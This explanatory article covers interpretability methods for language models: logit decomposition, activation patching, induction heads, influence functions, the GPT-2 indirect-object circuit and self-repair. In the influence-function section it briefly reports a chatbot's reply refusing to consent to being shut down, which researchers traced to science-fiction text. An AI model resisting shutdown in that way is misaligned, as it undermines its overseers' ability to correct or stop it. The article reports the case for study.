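# Why Next-Token Probabilities in Large Generative Models Are Hard to Explain

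## From a context to a probability for every next token

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how a text will continue, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as a comma. The model takes all the tokens so far, called the context, and computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probabilities sum to 1. A program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. A chatbot's answer is generated by repeating this loop many times.

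Developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but they don't write the rules that produce the probabilities. The network's parameters, the billions of numbers that set how its parts connect, start at random values. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts them to make the token that came next in the training text slightly more likely. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can record every number it computes for a given text, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

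Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the inside of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for the field. It defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

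### One prompt through the network

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, perhaps splitting "Colosseum" into pieces, and replaces each token with an identification number. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token, a long list of numbers that also has to reflect the token's position in the text. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, each vector has 12,288 entries, according to the table of model sizes in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026).

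This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the network keeps for each token position. The stream passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two stages.

In each layer, the attention heads act first, and GPT-3 has 96 of them per layer. A head working at the last position, "in", compares the numbers there with those at each earlier position, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at "in". It cannot use information from later positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token to another, and treats where a head reads from as separable from what it copies. The word "Colosseum" can affect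 what follows "in" only if at least one head moves information in this way.

The second stage consists of MLP neurons, which process each position separately. A neuron multiplies the entries of the stream by its own input weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then scales its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, a layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which would give GPT-3 about 4.7 million neurons in total.

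Heads and neurons only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have written. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream at "in" to a standard size. For each token in the vocabulary, it then multiplies the rescaled stream entry by entry with that token's stored vector and adds up the products. The total is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number.

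### From scores to a printed token

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(i) for the logit of token i,

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris", with logits of 4, 2 and 1. The three exponentials add up to 64.7, and each token's share of that total is its probability.

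| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Italy | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Paris | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

"Rome" is 7.39 times as probable as "Italy". Because both probabilities have the same denominator, it cancels when one divides them, which leaves

p(i) / p(j) = exp(z(i) − z(j))

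and here that is exp(2), or 7.39. Now raise the logit of "Paris" from 1 to 5 and leave the others alone. "Rome" falls from 0.84 to 0.26 although nothing about its own score has changed, and "Italy" falls from 0.11 to 0.04. "Rome" remains 7.39 times as probable as "Italy". Adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing at all. A token's probability therefore depends on every rival in the vocabulary, while the odds between two tokens depend only on their logit difference. This is why so much interpretability work sets out to explain logit differences. Their unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

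Generating text requires choosing a token from the distribution at each step. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Xiao and Zhu also describe top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. As the last two columns of the table show, a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it.

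*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats a language model as a distribution combined with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Once the random number is known, the output is determined. In the example above, a number below 0.84 would give "Rome", one between 0.84 and 0.96 "Italy", and anything higher "Paris". So if "Paris" appears, part of the reason is the random number, which can't be found by studying the network. The sampling rule can also hide what the network computed. Simmons imagines a model that responds to a request for a coin toss with probabilities of 0.51 for "Heads" and 0.49 for "Tails". With greedy decoding, that model would print "Heads" every time.

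The network itself produces the distribution, which is what needs explaining. Calibration, meaning whether predictions given a probability of 0.84 are right 84% of the time, is a separate matter.

Many models that generate images or audio work the same way. Their tokens stand for small patches of an image or short stretches of sound, and another program turns the finished sequence into pixels or a waveform.

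### What each part added

Since the final residual stream is a sum, and a logit comes from multiplying and adding, one can split the logit into the same parts as the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the split out in full. With w(t) for the stored vector of token t, a dot for the entry-by-entry multiplication and addition, and r for the size by which the final normalisation divides,

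logit(t) = [w(t)·(starting vector) + sum of w(t)·(output of each head) + sum of w(t)·(output of each MLP layer)] / r

The size r depends on all the parts together. If we hold r at the value recorded for the prompt, the logit is the sum of definite contributions, one from each part. Subtracting one token's contributions from another's, part by part, splits the difference between their logits in the same way.

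Gao and Gao (2026) did this for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 attention heads each, in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompts listed example sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints. The model then had to label a new sentence. With twelve examples in the prompt, the correct label's log-probability was on average 0.68 nats higher than the wrong one's, which makes it about twice as probable. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66 nats to this gap, heads in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11. The parts added up to the model's actual gap with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

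Such a list divides a token's logit among components, but it cannot divide the token's probability, because softmax is strongly non-linear, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out. For example, two components might each add 2 to the logit of "Italy", raising it from 0 to 4, while "Rome" stays at 4 and "Paris" at 1. The component counted first raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.11, and the other raises it from 0.11 to 0.49. Either component can be counted first, so neither has a natural share of the probability.

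Holding r fixed also introduces error, because removing a head's output would change r and therefore the weight of everything else in the sum. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares attention heads' contributions, calculated with r fixed, with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream. The two differed on average by about half the size of the true effect in the unmodified model, but agreed exactly in a version retrained to work without the normalisation.

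The more serious limitation is that the list credits whichever component wrote to the logit last. A head's output may affect the answer only after a later MLP layer transforms it, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the direct score misses such a head. The problem is milder in Gao and Gao's model, where the heads that look up the matching examples, which they call readers, write little of the answer directly. But replacing the outputs of twenty readers with those from a prompt that called for the other label reproduced about sixty percent of the difference between the two prompts. Much of the readers' information reached the logits through later heads and MLP layers.

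Gao and Gao call their decomposition "an accounting identity" and rightly do not treat it as evidence for their account of the mechanism, since the contributions would also add up correctly in an untrained network with random parameters. Knowing exactly how much each head added to a score does not tell us why it added that much, or what it would add on the next prompt. By the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, an explanation must support prediction, so a list of contributions that adds up to the output does not yet explain it.

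### Three questions about one output

Someone who asks why a model put "Rome" first may want any of three different things.

They may be asking which internal steps produced the probability. A good answer would trace how information about the Colosseum reached the last position and what the later layers did with it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a model made a particular decision from research into how it solves a general class of problems. An answer for this prompt may not apply to other landmarks.

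Someone asking why a model predicted "Rome" may want to know why that token scored higher than a particular alternative. The answer depends on the alternative. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally has no effect on the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but it could account for most of the difference between "Rome" and "Italy". Ferrando and colleagues recommend naming the alternative, because a single token's score mixes together grammar, meaning and competition from near-synonyms.

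The remaining question is why training produced a network that does this. One approach is training-data attribution, which looks for the training examples that most influenced a given output. Ferrando and colleagues report doubts about whether the established methods apply to language models, but they also describe newer methods efficient enough for large models. Even a detailed account of the internal steps does not explain why training produced them. Gao and Gao asked why their model spreads its lookup over so many readers when each one already separates the classes, if weakly. If the readers only strengthened the same signal, amplifying a few of them should make up for losing the rest. Disabling seventeen of twenty worsened the model's predictions by 0.89 nats on one set of prompts, and multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of that. The seventeen evidently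 carried information that the three lacked. Gao and Gao write that the reason training produced this arrangement "remains open".

### Testing an explanation by interference

To find the mechanism behind a list of contributions, researchers change something inside the network and observe the output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the main ideas with an invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two of its components matter. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

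Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit of "Prize", since the neuron no longer receives "Nobel". In a real network ablation is imprecise, because a head may carry several kinds of information and ablation removes all of them at once. It can also miss heads that matter, because if either of two heads is enough, removing only one changes nothing.

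Patching is more selective, since it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one MLP layer, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that layer's output with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experiment cannot reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that detect English text.

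Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the patch also matters. Patching activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activations are necessary, while patching the original activations into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient. In the Nobel example, the head is necessary but not sufficient, because when it is restored in a run on two random words, the neuron still lacks the input from "Peace".

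The head, the neuron and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of the network said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers who report a circuit do not usually claim that it is the smallest one that could produce the behaviour.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. The usual test for a circuit is to keep its components, replace everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. Gao and Gao kept 79 of their model's 1,152 heads, together with the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the last position with outputs from similar prompts. On prompts with rare words as labels, the correct label's lead, originally 1.14 nats, fell by 0.47. It fell by 0.98 when they kept a random set of heads of about the same size. That is decent evidence for the circuit, but a faithfulness score means little unless one knows what replaced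 the missing components. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text instead, the chosen heads did no better than random ones.

### Why the inside is hard to read

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, the people it affects may lack the expertise to read it, or its operations may not correspond to the concepts people reason with. In the third case, even an expert with full access cannot say in ordinary terms what the algorithm is doing.

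Disclosure or an outside audit addresses secrecy, and training or hired specialists address a lack of expertise, but none of these helps much with the mismatch. The parameters of Qwen3-4B are public, and the people who study it know how transformers work, so the difficulties that Gao and Gao met come almost entirely from the mismatch. Another example of the mismatch is that many individual neurons respond to several unrelated sorts of input, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. According to one hypothesis, superposition, this happens because networks store more concepts than they have neurons.

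The nine cases below range from repeated phrases in small networks to medical advice. For each, we need to establish what the researchers explained about the output and what we can reasonably believe about it based on that explanation. Explaining why a network produced an output may not show that the output is true. For example, a complete account of why "Rome" was more probable than "Paris" would not show that the Colosseum is in Rome, which we can check on a map without knowing how the network works.

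## Repeated phrases that counting and copying explain

An n-gram model is a language model that gets its probabilities directly from a table of how many times each short token sequence occurs in the training text. Andrey Markov counted pairs of letters this way in 1913, as Shardlow and Przybyła recount in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), and the method works equally well for words.

Suppose that "once upon a" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and that the next word is "time" in 980 of those cases. A model that counts sequences of four words gives

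p(time | once upon a) = 980 / 1,000 = 0.98

where the bar means "given". Someone who asks why the number is 0.98 can read the 1,000 passages and work out what would change it. Deleting one of the 980 lowers the probability by 0.00002, to 979/999. Deleting one of the 20 in which another word came next raises it by about 0.001, which is fifty times as much. Whatever came before "once upon a" makes no difference, because the table has no place for it. Anyone who has the table can predict the model's output on any input, so this explanation meets the standard of Sharkey and colleagues.

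Short contexts predict badly, and long ones rarely recur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible contexts of 20 tokens. A training set of 4.6 trillion tokens contains fewer than 10^13 of them. Most of the missing contexts are gibberish, but a sensible new sentence will usually be missing too, and then the ratio is zero divided by zero. The usual remedy, called back-off, is to drop the earliest tokens until the remaining context occurs in the training text. If a story introduced a dragon fifteen words ago, back-off will probably drop that mention, so the prediction can't take it into account.

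### How far counts describe a transformer

A transformer has no such table, but training moves its predictions towards the same ratios, at least for contexts that occur often. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how closely counts describe a transformer's predictions. The main model had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Another, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on Wikipedia.

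Nguyen's rules use at most the last seven tokens, and each rule can keep a token, drop it or let any token stand in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase and another counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", any one token, and "dog":

p(slept) = count(the \* dog slept) / count(the \* dog \*)

where \* stands for any token. There are 378 different rules of this kind. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution came closest to the transformer's. The most probable token under that rule was also the transformer's in 79% of cases on new children's stories and 68% on new Wikipedia text. After "Roxy loved to", for example, the transformer's first choice was "play". The closest rule, which counted what followed a full stop, any one token and "loved to", gave "play" as well.

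These percentages are high partly because Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the transformer's output. A single back-off rule, fixed in advance, matched only 57% of top predictions on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. With enough rules to choose from, some rule will match whatever the transformer predicts. Nguyen gives the example of a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token. Nguyen's rules do better than that, since their whole distributions also came closer to the transformer's as the set grew. But turning the closest rule's distribution into the transformer's would still require moving an average of 27% of the probability to other tokens on the stories, and 39% on Wikipedia.

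Nguyen calls the rules descriptive rather than explanatory, because the method gives no way to know beforehand which rule will fit. One partial guide is that rules tended to fit well where five models, trained on the same stories in different orders, made similar predictions. This held even for some contexts that were rare in the training text.

Even if a rule matched every prediction a transformer made, the transformer might compute its predictions another way. If "once upon a time" appears in a document and "once upon a" appears again later, a network might continue with "time" because its parameters store the phrase, or because it copies the word from earlier in the document. The output is the same either way. There is also some direct evidence against treating a transformer as a compressed table of counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites a proof that transformers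 can represent any n-gram model, but finds that they learn arbitrary n-gram probabilities less well than simple counting does.

A string of random tokens, repeated once, is a good way to tell storage from copying. The string almost certainly never occurred in training, so stored counts would not help a model predict the second copy, but copying from the first would.

### Copying from earlier in the prompt

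Many transformers predict the second copy of a random string very well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute this to induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern of the form A B … A with B. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. On the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works as follows:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token. The residual stream at "sat" now also records that "cat" came just before.
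2. At the final "cat", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so the head gives that position a high weight.
3. The induction head copies "sat" from there to the last position, in a form that raises the logit of "sat".

The induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, so it attends to the word after the first "cat". The rule works for any A and B, so it needs no stored statistics about cats. It requires two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues had already worked out this mechanism from the parameters of a two-layer model without MLP layers.

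Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this one, the earlier head finds the previous "cat" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A model using either mechanism passes the test with random tokens, so even a well-designed behavioural test doesn't show which computation a model performs.

The evidence that induction heads cause the copying is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. As a broad measure of how much a model gains from a longer context, they used the difference between its loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Early in training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short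 period. One-layer models showed neither change.

The researchers also intervened on the models, since two things that appear together may have a common cause. They changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token without help from another. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the later token's advantage. The researchers did no ablations on their largest models and describe the evidence there as mostly correlational.

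The account also predicts particular mistakes. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models that had just formed induction heads became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". This decline is better evidence for the account than another correct prediction would be, since a general improvement at English would not explain it.

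### Which heads learn from examples

Olsson and colleagues also proposed, more ambitiously, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means using information in the prompt to improve predictions, without changing the parameters. Some of the heads that copied random strings could also match text that was similar rather than identical. One of them, in a 40-layer model, processed lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word names a month or a colour and whether the second names an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category.

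Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation, based on function vectors, on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a pattern of activations that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found that only some of the heads behind these vectors act like induction heads on random tokens. To find the heads behind function vectors, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers to the examples in the models' prompts. They then replaced a head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

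The two kinds of head were mostly distinct, but heads that scored high on one test tended to score fairly high on the other. This overlap had distorted the results of earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy on new examples as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

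This doesn't overturn the ablations by Olsson and colleagues, who measured something else. On their measure, which compares the 500th and 50th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two different abilities, repeating a phrase and inferring a task from ten examples. The copying mechanism still explains repeated text, but it now looks wrong, or at best seriously incomplete, as an explanation of how large models learn a task from examples.

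A head's role can also change during training. In the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps a network learn the more complex one, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

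An induction head can explain why "sat" became more likely relative to other tokens after the second "The cat". It doesn't explain the exact probability of "sat", which also depends on the rest of the network. Induction heads are also part of larger circuits, including the one for choosing between names, covered in the next section.

### Tracing an output to the training data

We can know how a network copies a phrase without knowing which training passages made it likely to predict "time" after "once upon a". With the n-gram table, we can measure a passage's effect by deleting it and counting again. Doing the same for a transformer means retraining the network without the passage, which takes too much compute to repeat for every passage.

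Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Writing f for the log-probability of the output and L(z) for the loss on a training passage z, the influence of z is

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇ is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. On the right of the formula, ∇L(z) gives the direction in which extra training on the passage would push the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the parameters move, and its inverse converts the push into an estimated shift. Multiplying by ∇f gives the effect of that shift on the output. H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so researchers approximate it.

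Grosse and colleagues define influence so that a value of 1 means adding one more copy of the passage would raise the output's log-probability by one nat. For the eight outputs whose distributions they plotted, no passage reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. So these outputs seem to depend slightly on each of a great many passages rather than on a short list of sources.

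The highest-ranked passages can still be informative. One output was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that its crew must leave. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that the reply imitates similar scenes in the training text. They also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

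Such rankings call for caution because the calculations covered only the MLP parameters and a fraction of the training text. The models used were also smaller than the chatbot that wrote the reply, and had not yet gone through the further training that makes a chatbot. The method deals with small changes around the finished parameters, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. It would presumably be poor at identifying which passages gave a model its induction heads. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, and argue that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

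Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small models. They trained one model on the full text and a second on the same text after removing all the sentences they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences showed the same pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten supported the fact. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

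It isn't clear how much of this is error. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may really help a model prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself", and frequent mentions of Paris may make "Paris" a likelier answer. Retraining without the sentences for facts that the Wikipedia corpus covered lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 percentage points, which suggests that support for a fact is spread across many sentences. Removing sentences sometimes improved answers. A model trained without the sentences about Warsaw, a rival answer, correctly chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, while the model trained on all the sentences got it wrong.

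OLMoTrace solves a simpler problem, finding where the words of a model's answer occur in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025, *OLMoTrace*) built it for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. An alphabetical index of the data lets the program find the longest exact matches without reading all 4.6 trillion tokens. The program keeps long matches made of uncommon words and shows documents that contain them, within 4.5 seconds on average. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents, often with a link to the original web page.

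That is useful for checking the claim, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output. The model might have written the same sentence without any one of them, and OLMoTrace doesn't estimate whether it would have. OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model has reworded. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke longer matches into short pieces common to many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first.

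*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) reproduces a passage in which GPT-4, given the beginning of a *New York Times* article, continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. Coincidence is not a serious possibility for a match this long, so the article, or a copy of it, explains the wording. This explanation leaves out how the network stored the text and which components retrieved it.

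*Concept Influence* (2026) estimates the influence of training examples on a concept instead of on the probability of a particular text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds examples of a specific trait more directly, while the standard method tends to return examples that share generic concepts with the prompt. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind its answer. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, it named the right dataset 96% of the time on average over five datasets. But a separate, much smaller model that classified the finished answers scored 98%, so a correct label doesn't prove that the first model has any special access to where its answer came from.

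## Many reported circuits for choosing one name

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to choose which of the two earlier names to copy. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, chooses "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this choice through the model's 144 attention heads. Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

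Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Their circuit deals only with these odds. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names.

A simple rule gets every test sentence right: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To find the heads that carry out this rule, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only one chosen later component. If the logit difference fell, the head had been contributing through that route. They found 26 heads in seven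 classes.

### From the repeated name to the answer

Three classes of heads detect that "John" occurs twice. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. Four induction heads also detect the repetition, using the output of two previous-token heads, but they attend to the word just after the first "John". Induction heads normally copy that next word, but here their output mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John".

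Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then suppress the repeated name. They work at the last position, where they give the second "John" about half of their attention, and their output makes the next group of heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found that this output carries two signals, one for the name itself and one for the position of its first occurrence. To separate the signals, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly followed a simple sum:

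logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. T works the same way for the name signal, but is 0 when that signal refers to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The model gave −3.16, so it preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

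Three name movers copy the remaining name to the output. They give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this copying by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

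Two negative name movers attend to names but lower their logits instead of raising them. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes during training. The last class consists of eight backup name movers, which have little effect unless the name movers are removed.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept these 26 heads at the positions where they act and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. The circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. However, all the MLP layers were still running, and the circuit doesn't include what they contribute. Removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John".

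The 87% is also a weak reason to prefer this circuit to others. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues argue that the larger circuit is more complete, meaning that it behaves more like the full model when both lose the same heads. It did much better than the smaller circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, some left the larger circuit and the model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

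Predicting a new mistake is a better test of the account. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and they did not work out what the heads do on these sentences.

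### When other heads take over

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although it should have ruined the model's performance on this task. Heads that had contributed little now raised the logit of "Mary", while the negative heads became less negative and one of them began to help. Wang and colleagues chose eight of the newly important heads as the backup class, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one of these, which already attended to the correct name in the intact model but added only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers were removed, it added 0.21.

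This compensation is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements, such as one naming the sport Honus Wagner played. A later attention layer often contributed more to compensate. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

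An invented example shows how this distorts an ablation experiment. Suppose a main head, a backup head and a negative head contribute to the lead of "Mary" over "John" as follows:

| Part | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after removing the main head |
|---|---|---|
| Main head | +2.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Negative head | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +1.6 | +1.6 |
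| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The main head contributed 2.0 to the lead, but removing it lowers the lead by only 0.6. Another head that contributed 0.8 and had no backup would look more important. Removing the backup head alone would lower the lead by just 0.1, so testing the heads one at a time would make both look minor, although removing both would lower the lead by 1.5 even with the negative head partly compensating.

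*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. For the logit difference here, that gives −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, of which the backup head supplies 0.8 and the negative head 0.6. If the negative head was responding to the main head's output, it was already cancelling 0.6 of the main head's contribution in the intact model. The main head's net contribution was then 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and only the backup head hides part of it, by adding 0.8 when the main head is removed.

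*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent self-repair on the name task is the cancelling kind, in which the opposition is present before anything is removed. Cancelling can't explain all of the self-repair, given the backup head whose contribution tripled. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one after another, the backup heads' contribution grew and the opposing heads' suppression fell almost to zero.

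Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose when they removed a head that had been raising it.

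Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can still partly work despite this repair, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and removing one still causes a visible drop when the repair is incomplete. That is less reassuring for the name task, where the repair was nearly complete. It is also unclear what a head's importance means when the model can do almost as well without it.

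### How the test changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test behind the 87% figure with other reasonable settings. They removed individual connections between components instead of whole heads, substituted activations from other sentences instead of averages, or ignored the positions at which each head acts. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did, while others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher probability. When they tested the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it, as a set of connections at particular positions, the median score was well above 100%.

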